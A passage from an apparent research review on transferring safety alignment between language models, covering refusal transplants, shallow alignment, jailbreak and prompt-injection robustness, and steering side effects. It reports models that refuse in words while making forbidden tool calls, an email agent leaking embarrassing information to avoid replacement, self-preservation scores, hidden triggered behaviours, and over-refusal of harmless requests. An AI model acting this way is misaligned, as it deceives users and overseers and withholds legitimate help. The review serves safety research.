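Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. In each of six searches, they started with the most effective block and repeatedly added whichever remaining block helped most. The most effective block was layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) in all six searches, so they conclude that refusals are concentrated there.

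The individual results are less striking. On SGXSTest, the block containing layers 8 to 11 tied with four others in the RealSafe pair, and no single block produced any refusals in the Llama pair. The block ranked first in both pairs only through a tie-break that counted other safe answers. In the larger test, the block restored 13 of 100 refusals, compared with 11 for the next-best block.

In the Llama pair, refusals seem to depend on many layers changing at once. Copying the eight MLP blocks one at a time produced a total of one refusal on AdvBench, while copying them together produced 17. This is perhaps because the difference between the weights also includes ordinary instruction tuning.

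Adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals. In the RealSafe pair, six blocks gave 24 refusals on TwinPrompt and all seven gave 19. In the Llama pair, refusals on SGXSTest fell from 8 to 4 when the seventh of eight blocks was added. Such interactions are plausible, since each block was trained together with the others in its own model. But the evidence for any particular drop is weak, because the models' outputs were partly random and the searches picked the best combinations on the same prompts used to score them. Three runs happened to test the same model, since copying all seven RealSafe blocks gives the same result in any order. They refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts, which shows how large the random variation can be. The drop in the larger test, from 64 refusals to 61 out of 100, could easily be chance.

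EnchTable's results also show that refusals can be restored without changing layers 8 to 11, which had seemed crucial. The version in the table above edited only layers 12 to 19. Another version edited only attention weights and still reduced the programming model's unsafe answers from 80.2% to 2.9%. Zong and colleagues measured where one round of alignment training had stored its changes, whereas EnchTable trains a new safety vector within whichever weights the operator selects. Several different parts of a network seem able to hold such a vector.

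### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue against the kind of separation that LSSF assumes. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They first computed each model's alignment update (its aligned weights minus its base weights) and found the update's main directions. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should disturb them more than useful fine-tuning.

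Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. These directions held no greater share of the harmful change than of the mathematics change. Keeping the part along these directions, rather than along random ones, made the mathematics training more effective and the harmful training more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

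In the second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the harm a model learned from a mixed training set, in which 20% of the examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics. Training on this mixture raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 74% to 81%, but also raised its average harm rating from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. As the researchers removed more of the change along the alignment directions, both harm and accuracy fell. Removing random directions instead reduced harm about as quickly and lowered accuracy less.

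They also compared the main directions of different weight changes. The useful and harmful changes overlapped the most, more than the harmful change overlapped with the alignment update it partly undoes. In models trained only for safety, the useful change overlapped with the safety change more than the harmful change did.

These experiments are good evidence against a defence that filters fine-tuning through the main directions of an alignment update. They do not rule out every kind of separation, because a small set of weights or a minor direction could still affect refusals without standing out in the whole update.

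The paper's final experiment, on activations, supports less than its conclusion claims. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts produce activations that vary along much the same directions, and took this as evidence that models don't represent them separately. But two groups of points can lie at opposite ends of the same line, where a simple threshold would tell them apart. The success of Chen and colleagues' classifier for harmful answers suggests that some such separation exists.

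The transplant study and the subspace study are therefore compatible. Zong and colleagues asked which matrices transfer refusals from an aligned model to its unaligned counterpart, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether any directions affect only safety. Refusals can depend heavily on the MLPs even if the same weights serve many other functions. The 33 unwanted refusals in the RealSafe pair are a clear example of this entanglement.

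The conflict with LSSF is more direct, but the two papers use different subspaces. LSSF takes its directions from the model's outputs during refusals, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues take theirs from changes in the weights. The preserved BBH score shows that an operator can add refusals without damaging reasoning, but not that the added directions distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Running LSSF's edited models on XSTest or OR-Bench would test that.

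## Does the recipient gain values or a habit of refusing?

Most experiments on transplants count refusals, so they provide little evidence about why the recipient refuses. The recipient may have gained only a habit of giving a stock reply when a request contains certain cues. If it had gained something closer to values, it would distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that look similar, and its actions would match its words.

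### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The argument that the recipient gains only a habit of refusing starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in the 2023 paper that introduced the LIMA instruction set. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly selects the format of its answers. The original evidence was that training on 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good instruction follower. Later that year, a method called URIAL achieved much of the same effect with a carefully written prompt and no training. The token analysis of proxy-tuning also supported the hypothesis.

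Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more fine-tuning than this. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of the dispute on vague terms and offer a measurable version. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of the task as

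C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ

Alignment is superficial, in one sense, if a short program is enough to get a high score on a hard task. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or the weights of an adapter.

The hypothesis does well by this measure. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The critics are also partly right, because the last gains can require much more information. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. After ordinary post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

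These results help explain how a small donor can change a large recipient so much. But a short program doesn't have to produce shallow behaviour. If a pretrained model already represents the difference between right and wrong, getting it to act on that difference might take no more information than getting it to apologise. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not safety.

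In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a Llama 2 base model except the matrix that produces its logits, and trained that matrix to imitate the chat model's output. The 7B model's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, a safety benchmark, fell from 66% to zero, the same as the chat model's. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 3.7% to only 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. In one problem it copied the chat model's orderly layout but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

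To reuse the correction on other models, they then trained a linear map from the base model's highest logits to the change that alignment makes. A map trained on the 7B models cut the 13B base model's harmful answers from 80% to zero. It also raised that model's arithmetic accuracy from 6.6% to 16.8%, but this was only about 40% of the gain from full alignment, so refusals seem easier to transplant than reasoning.

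The arithmetic result is weaker evidence that some of alignment is deep. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that training only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so when it fails to produce an ability, the model may still have learned that ability in pretraining. The safety result has a different weakness, because Chen, Perin and colleagues used four benchmarks and none of them measures over-refusal.

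### Why a few opening words go so far

Safety training often changes little beyond the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned and base models token by token on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. In another test, they started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B, although neither model had safety training.

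The reverse also worked. When the researchers started an aligned model's answer with harmful text, the chance of a harmful continuation rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training takes this shortcut. The usual training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Its derivative with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the derivative is −0.95, so training raises that word's logit strongly. Once the answer has begun "I cannot help with", the base model might already give the next word a probability of 0.95, so the derivative is only −0.05. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to begin refusals, because the base model can already continue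 them.

Their measurements support a milder version of this. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but levelled off at around 0.5 instead of approaching 1. This happened for both harmful answers and refusals, which is why a harmful answer, once begun, is as hard to leave as a refusal.

This would make transplants look easy, because the donor would only have to get the recipient to start a refusal, and the recipient could finish it using what it learned in pretraining. The ALIGNBEAM results fit this explanation, since mixing three tokens did nearly as well as mixing twenty and a fixed opening did as well as a donor. A high refusal rate on openly harmful requests may show only that the recipient started with the opening words of a refusal.

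Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout answers to harmful prompts but only slightly on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), most of the change is in an assessment of the request that the model writes before replying.

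The transplant method matters more with donors like these. A logit offset applied at every token could pass on a change that extends through the whole answer, while a method that borrows only the first six tokens would lose most of that change.

### Reviving a refusal partway through an answer

A model that has begun a harmful answer may still be able to recognise it as harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a simple way to bring the refusal back. Chat models read a short marker, called the assistant header, just before each of their replies. Because training places refusals directly after this header, the researchers insert it again in the middle of an answer:

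1. Every 100 tokens or so, pause and make a temporary copy of the conversation.
2. Add the assistant header to the copy and let the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, return it and stop. Otherwise, discard the copy and carry on with the original answer.

One test started Gemma-2-9B-it's answers with 500 tokens of harmful text. Without the header, the model then refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks. With the header inserted, it refused 79% to 94% of the time. A version of the model trained to recover from harmful openings refused 47% to 61% of the time.

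A second version of the method applies a linear classifier to the activations at the inserted header. It caught at least 99.7% of the harmful answers on each benchmark. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it still caught more than 99% of those that began with 100 harmful tokens. On XSTest's safe prompts, the classifier raised false alarms 0.4% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the first version. The model alone refused 14.0% of these prompts. The other two figures count only alarms from the added check, so they don't show that the whole system refused less often.

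These results suggest that the model has learned more than an opening phrase, because its activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text hundreds of tokens into an answer. But the model acts on that difference mainly at the point where training taught it to refuse, which looks like a habit. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the classifier learned to detect it from labelled examples.

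The signal was weakest immediately after the prompt, when there was no answer yet to examine. Many transplants have to decide whether to refuse at this point. Any-Depth Alignment doesn't solve the problem for an unaligned recipient, because it relies on refusals the model has already learned. An operator could perhaps have an aligned donor read the unfinished answer after its own header, but that would be a different method and need its own tests.

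Safety training can also leave traces that an ordinary refusal test misses. Huang and colleagues found that after later fine-tuning reversed a model's alignment, the model relearned it faster than it had the first time. The earlier training had left something behind, but this could be a dormant habit rather than values, since a habit could also return quickly.

### Recognising harm without using moral judgement

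*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing how a model refuses with how it judges right and wrong. It tracks both through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using the intermediate checkpoints released by the model's developer. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed early in pretraining and were nearly final by its end. The refusal direction mostly formed after pretraining, as its cosine similarity to the closest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, where 1 would mean the same direction.

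Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed its score on moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the moral directions changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals stopped growing after a single direction that represents harm.

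If other models work this way, transplanting a refusal direction would give the recipient a reaction to signs of harm without changing its moral knowledge. A base model may already have much of that knowledge, but it lacks a connection between the knowledge and its behavior. The transplanted direction wouldn't necessarily create that connection.

But this is too much to conclude from the swapping experiment, which used only OLMo-3. In a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals drew on broader moral content. The low similarity between the refusal and judgement directions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Reblitz-Richardson thinks the architecture alone would probably produce some separation.

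*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) added the refusal direction to models' activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. An operator therefore risks transferring a habit of refusing without any sense of when to refuse.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

If a model's refusal reflected a judgement about the request, that judgement should also affect what the model does. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this in *Mind the GAP* with six models that could call tools, such as a database of patient records. They wrote seven scenarios for each of six fields, including medicine, finance and law. Most scenarios used a jailbreak to ask for forbidden data. They varied the system prompt, the wording of the request and the monitoring of tool calls, and ran each combination three times. Including some legitimate requests as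 controls, this gave 17,420 usable results.

Fixed rules determined whether each tool call was forbidden, and pattern matching determined whether the final message was a refusal. The table gives percentages of the jailbreak runs.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal and forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refusal and forbidden call, safety prompt |
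|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 7 | 4 |

Even when the system prompt told the models to refuse improper requests, they combined a refusal with a forbidden tool call 219 times, in about 5% of runs. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use. It made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused (79.3%). Under the same prompt, Claude did so in 7.2% of the runs where it refused.

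Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal by the first message after the tool calls had ended, so some models may have fetched the data, seen what it was and then declined to reveal it. That is still a failure, because the call itself can do damage, but it is different from refusing first and acting afterwards. In most fields, any call to a tool that accesses data counted as forbidden, so a model that looked something up before deciding would also have failed.

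Avoiding forbidden calls is not clear evidence of the models' judgement either. Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time.

None of these systems was a transplant, but the results are a reason for caution about using such models as donors. If a method corrects only the opening words, the recipient generates any later tool call without correction. A logit offset would also apply to the tokens of the call, but it would help only if the small model's tuning had covered tool use. PRISM is unusual because it measured the proposed calls themselves.

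### What remains of the original model

Reasoning about safety before answering should produce something deeper than a stock refusal. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies models that learn this kind of reasoning from a stronger teacher. The teacher reads a safety policy, writes out its reasoning and then replies. The student is fine-tuned on the reasoning and the reply, without the policy. This method uses training rather than a transplant at inference time, but it raises the same question of how much of the original model remains.

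In experiments combining seven teachers with six students, unsafe behaviour remained in students of every size, but it was inconsistent. When a student gave an unsafe answer, it often answered the same prompt safely in more than half of eight attempts. At the end of unsafe answers, the student's activations were closer to those of the same model before safety training than at the end of safe ones.

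Pathmanathan and Huang's method samples eight answers and keeps the one whose activations differ most from the original model's. On average, this gave a relative reduction in attack success rate of 28.2% on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. It also lowered scores on GSM8K by 7.6% and on MMLU by 11.4%, which is more than the "minimal loss" the paper describes. With ordinary instruction-tuned models, the method had almost no effect on safety.

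The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the unsafe answers come from the original model. The training added a new way of responding to harmful prompts, so any answer that lacks it would tend to resemble the old model's, whatever caused the lapse. Still, unsafe answers from the original model are probably a bigger problem for a transplant, because fine-tuning at least changes the student's weights, while most inference-time methods leave the original model in place and correct it from outside.

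### What a small donor misses and what it passes on

A donor can't identify danger in a request that it doesn't understand. Suppose the recipient's log-odds of refusing a request x are L(x), and a logit offset adds d(x) at the first word. The combined log-odds are

L(x) + d(x)

Suppose the donor can't distinguish a harmful request h from a harmless request b, perhaps because doing so requires advanced chemistry. Then d(h) = d(b), so the difference between the two requests is still L(h) − L(b), as it was before the transplant, and any ability to tell them apart has to come from the recipient.

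If L is −1 for the harmful request and −3 for the harmless one, the recipient refuses the harmful request 27% of the time and the harmless one 5% of the time. An offset of 2 raises these rates to 73% and 27%. The donor has only made the system more likely to refuse both requests, though the higher refusal rate on the harmful one makes it look much safer.

A donor may also refuse a request because it doesn't understand it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful and harmless requests in mathematical bold characters, which Mistral-7B could not read. The model refused them all, so as a donor it would have scored perfectly on the harmful ones.

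Over-refusal is the fault that transplants have most visibly passed on. A half-billion-parameter donor, for example, made ALIGNBEAM refuse most of XSTest. Weak reasoning can also transfer. When Pathmanathan and Huang used a 1.5B teacher, its 14B student lost about half of its general ability. The safest teachers didn't reliably produce the safest students, so an operator can't choose a donor by its safety score alone.

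Hidden faults are harder to detect. Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work in which models kept a secret behaviour through safety training and showed it only when a trigger appeared. In principle, a logit offset would pass on such a behaviour if tuning had introduced it, because the offset contains everything that tuning changed. If the tuned and untuned small models shared the fault, subtracting one from the other would tend to cancel it. Methods that use the donor's words or probabilities without this subtraction could pass on either kind of fault. A fixed steering vector is less likely to pass on a triggered behaviour, because it adds the same numbers whatever the prompt.

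### How to measure transferred judgement

Testing a model's judgement requires harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones and call the result the harm gap. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on the same themes, a gap of 82 points. When the researchers replaced letters with lookalike characters and added instructions for reading them, the model refused 99% of both, so a test using only harmful requests would have made it look safer.

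The harm gap is a much better measure than the refusal rate, but it can still mislead. In the invented example above, it grew from 22 to 46 points although the donor could not tell the two requests apart. A better measure would be the AUC used for probes, which here is the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless request in which the system is more likely to refuse the harmful one. Adding the same amount to every request's log-odds of refusal does not change the AUC. An operator could estimate it by sampling many answers to each request from the recipient, the donor and the combined system. If the combined system scored higher than the recipient, the donor would have contributed some judgement. If it also scored higher than the donor, the recipient's own understanding would be contributing too.

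The fixed refusal opening is a good control if the operator adjusts both systems to refuse the same number of harmless requests. If the donor then stops no more harmful requests than the fixed opening does, it has transferred only a style of refusing. The comparison should also include answers that already contain harmful text, to test whether the system can stop partway. Tasks with tools should be included too, scored by the calls the system makes and by whether it still completes legitimate work.

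## How well does it hold up under attack and in long conversations?

This section considers users who can only send text to the combined system and can't edit its weights, disconnect the donor or turn down a correction. Many of them mean no harm but use the system in ways its operator never tried, such as asking about new topics or carrying on one conversation for hours. Others use each reply to improve their next prompt. A system can handle unfamiliar, honest use and still fail against someone who adapts to it, so an operator has to test for both.

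### New topics

A safeguard built from examples of one kind of harm may not recognise another. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, tested this with small networks that judge from a model's activation h whether the answer so far is safe. The output b(h) is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. When it is negative, the system replaces the model's next change in activation with the nearest change u that satisfies

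∇b(h) · u ≥ −α b(h)

The left side is roughly how much u will raise b, and α sets the strength of the correction. If b(h) is −2 and α is 0.5, the correction has to raise b by about 1. Larger violations therefore get larger corrections, unlike with an ordinary steering vector. The correction acts where a transplanted steering vector would, but it isn't a transplant because the safety information comes from labelled answers.

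Tran and colleagues trained one network for each of 14 risk categories and tested them on new prompts from all 14. On its own, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time. This fell to 4.7% on average with a single category's network and 0.9% with all 14 combined. The networks must respond to something the categories share, which could be either the danger itself or the style of a dangerous request. Protection seems harder to carry over to another language than to another risk category, since RESTA's safety vector was less effective in Vietnamese.

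### How constitutional adapters are made

The fullest evidence on long contexts and long conversations comes from Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*. They first trained adapters on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the results generalised poorly to new attacks. They then switched to text that contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks at all:

1. Claude Opus 5 extracts principles from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have. It then invents situations that put pressure on each principle, and writes advice conversations and stories in which an AI handles them well. After filtering, this corpus has about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens.
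2. Nearly the same process produces a control corpus of similar size from a handbook on careful work. The control covers subjects such as gardening and home repair and leaves out ethics.
3. The researchers train one adapter on each corpus, starting from the same initial values. Both adapters attach to a base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base.
4. They subtract the control adapter from the constitutional one and add the result, unchanged, to the instruct version of the model.

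For each attention matrix W that the adapters modify, the last step gives

W′ = W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

Each product BA is the change made by one adapter, where C marks the constitution adapter and K the control. The operator can change the strength α at any time. The difference has about 426,000 parameters, roughly one for every 11,000 in the model. In another version, the researchers learn directions to add to the activations, with a strength that depends on the activation, and subtract the control's additions in the same way.

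Subtracting a control adapter is meant to remove what both corpora teach, such as the style of synthetic documents, and leave the values. However, the control adapters mostly weakened the model's defences, so any benefit from subtracting one might come simply from pushing the model towards refusing. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this by applying the control adapters in reverse without the constitutional ones. This also weakened the defences, which counts against that explanation.

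The recipient is the instruct model, which gets no further training. The developer had already safety-trained it, so the experiment measures what the adapter adds to existing alignment and doesn't test whether the adapter could align a base model.

### Long contexts

To test long contexts, Lowet and Kurzeja placed up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses in front of a fixed attack prompt. When they used a system prompt, it came before the book. The system prompt protected the model less as the excerpt grew, and eventually the model did worse with it than without it at the same excerpt length. The constitutional and difference adapters kept working, as did a refusal vector computed from the instruct model's own activations.

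Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the model attends less to the system prompt as it gets further away, whereas an adapter acts at every token. This is plausible, and repeating the system prompt just before the attack would help test it. If that restored the protection, an operator could fix the problem without an adapter.

The test was also narrow. It used only one family of attack templates, because the filler strongly affected the others even without a defence. The filler was text from a book, so the test didn't show how the model's own earlier replies can influence what it does next in a conversation. Longer filler didn't steadily weaken the unprotected model, which resisted 45% of attacks with no filler, 53% with 8,192 tokens and 36% with 65,536.

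Long conversations would also be difficult for a donor that runs alongside the recipient, because it has to process the same context and still judge the request correctly. The main experiments on proxy-tuning and ALIGNBEAM used short prompts, so they provide little evidence of how well a donor can do this.

### One message or many

The table shows the percentage of attacks on Qwen3.5-4B that succeeded. These rates are calculated from the reported changes, and each adapter's rate is an average over three training runs. The system prompt is a short instruction to refuse harmful requests.

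| Type of attack | No added defence | System prompt | Refusal vector | Constitutional adapter | Difference adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewrites of a request (average of four) | 35 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Up to 75 random variations | 76 | 16 | 24 | 26 | 13 |
| Another model revises a single message | 44 | 26 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| Conversation that escalates gradually | 99 | 96 | 91 | 89 | 75 |
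| Conversation that starts from related topics | 95 | 90 | 88 | 77 | 59 |

Against single-message attacks, simpler defences do nearly as well as the difference adapter in some cases. The advantage is clear in multi-turn conversations, where the difference versions reduced attack success by about 30 points on average and the constitution-trained adapters and steering versions by about 15, compared with under 8 for the refusal vector and 4 or less for system prompts.

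But the model was so vulnerable to begin with that most conversational attacks still succeeded. The results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed: against gradual escalation, the three difference adapters gained 16, 22 and 34 points.

In the last three rows, the attacker is a language model that reads each reply before writing the next message, so these rows show results against an attacker who adapts. It follows a set strategy, though, and a determined person might find others. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attacks optimised against the adapter's weights, but a user who can only send prompts could not run those directly.

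### Misaligned behaviour, and the price of the adapter

A model can also behave badly when nobody asks for anything harmful. Lowet and Kurzeja had one model act out scenarios of up to 15 turns with Qwen3.5-4B while another scored Qwen's behaviour on a 10-point scale. The difference versions improved the scores for assisting harm, reinforcing delusions and giving in to users against better judgement by roughly 3 to 6 points on average. System prompts had no significant effect on the overall score. The constitution-trained versions made self-preservation worse, by 1.2 points for the adapter and 2.0 for the steering version. Subtracting the control removed most of this effect. The reason is unclear, and each score is based on only ten scenarios.

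In another test, the model worked as an email agent and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. It leaked the information in 39% of responses without a defence, 21% with a long system prompt drawn from the constitution, and about 3% with the difference adapter.

Part of such an improvement could come from the model getting worse at using tools, because a leak counted only if it appeared in a tool call. The control steering version, trained on text about everyday tasks, cut leaks to about 15% but also lowered accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 78% to 45%. The control adapter, by contrast, lowered tool accuracy by about 10 points without reducing leaks, so the difference adapter's result probably reflects what it learned from the constitution.

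At full strength, the difference versions raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points on average, about as much as the refusal vector did. On XSTest, where the model had refused 5% of the safe prompts, one difference adapter added 7 points and another added 35. The adapter that added 35 points also defended best in conversations, so some of its defence may come from a greater tendency to refuse. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the model already refused 76% of the safe prompts, so refusals had less room to rise.

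The adapter lowered scores on general knowledge and mathematics by less than 5 points, but on a programming benchmark it cut the share of tasks solved from 46% to 25%. Lowet and Kurzeja call the drawbacks in over-refusal, coding and tool use moderate, which seems generous for the coding result. The steering version solved 38% of the programming tasks. Both lost 13 to 14 points on tool use.

An operator can reduce these drawbacks by lowering the strength, α. At every strength tested, from 0.5 to 1.25, the difference adapters balanced defence in conversations against over-refusal better than the refusal vector did. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a provider could raise the strength for a suspicious user and keep it low for everyone else. They tested only fixed strengths, not a monitor that changes the strength during a conversation.

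The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the effects in the three other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent. Training an adapter directly on the instruct model worked better against conversational attacks, especially for Qwen, but often made the model refuse programming tasks. The study included no comparison with training all of the model's weights on the same corpus.

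### Steering for another purpose can weaken refusals

Steering vectors that operators use to change a model's personality or opinions can also interfere with safety by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They added each one to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often simple jailbreaks succeeded. Depending on the trait, the success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

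A trait's name is a poor predictor of its vector's effect. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The angle between the vector and the model's refusal direction is a better predictor. For one type of jailbreak, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

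If the overlap with refusal caused the whole problem, removing it should solve the problem. For a steering vector v and a refusal direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · r) r

This reduced the average effect on attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The refusal direction therefore predicts the damage much better than it explains it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusals may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the part the operator removed.

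A follow-up from the same research group, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), found a better repair, called CAST. It learns a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful prompts, instead of assuming that the refusal direction is the one to remove. It also limits how much the repair may change the intended behaviour or increase refusals of harmless prompts. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, across three steered traits and seven test conditions.

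| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

With the repair, attack success stayed within 5 points of the unsteered model's rate or fell below it, even for three types of attack that CAST had not used in training. The vectors had between 88% and 113% of their intended effect on average. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits on side effects from one Llama experiment, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered level, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 points.

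Li and Kasneci cite three other 2026 papers on the same side effect, but the evidence for the repair comes from only one group. CAST preserves existing refusals and doesn't create them, so the recipient model must already refuse well. An operator who combines a borrowed safety vector with a personality vector should test the two together.

### How much do fixed tests overstate safety?

Most safety benchmarks are lists of prompts written before the defence existed, so they don't test it against attackers who adapt to it. The best-documented measure of the difference this makes comes from work on a related problem, prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against fixed attacks and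 against attackers who revised their text after seeing what the agent did. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the best attack of each kind.

With Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. The gap was 11.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B, and the average gap for the two models was 15.8 points. Some defences that looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

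These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, since the agent has to ignore the attacker and still finish the user's work, whereas refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak. Subtracting 16 points from a transplant's score therefore wouldn't give a reliable measure of its real safety.

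Tran and colleagues tested steering defences against jailbreaks, which makes their results a closer comparison. Their fixed score averages nine attack methods, and their adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table shows attack success rates in percent for aligned models with no added defence, with Circuit Breaker (a trained adapter that disrupts harmful answers), and with BarrierSteer.

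| Model | No added defence, fixed | Adaptive | Circuit Breaker, fixed | Adaptive | BarrierSteer, fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 70.0 | 9.9 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 74.0 | 30.2 | 66.0 | 0.8 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 72.0 | 6.7 | 68.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 62.0 | 23.9 | 49.3 | 0.7 | 24.8 |

On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack but only about half of the adaptive ones, and its adaptive result varied greatly between runs. On Llama-2-7B, its protection was almost as strong against adaptive attacks as against fixed ones. BarrierSteer also had an advantage on the fixed test because it was trained on examples from the same nine attack methods, though with different harmful requests.

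The adaptive attack also did far better than the fixed ones against models with no added defence, so part of the gap may come from its being a stronger attack overall, not from its adapting to the defence. The sample also looks small, since nearly all the single-run results are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts.

Increasing the strength of the transplant can close much of the gap, but it also increases refusals and hurts performance. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the strength α from 0.01 to 0.3 lowered adaptive attack success from 25% to 1%, but refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 70% and the MMLU score fell from 56% to 44%. Even at the lower strength, the model solved only half as many arithmetic problems as before the transplant.

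A defence that learns from varied attacks may hold up better. He and colleagues trained two models against a simulated attacker that was rewarded for finding new kinds of attack as well as for succeeding. The models also had to check whether each action followed from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.9% against one model and 3.8% against the other. An operator could try training a donor model in the same way, but it is not known whether the robustness would survive a transplant.

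### Compared with a natively aligned model

Most of the results above come from adding a defence to a model that its developer had already aligned. Fair comparisons between transplanted alignment and the developer's own are harder to find.

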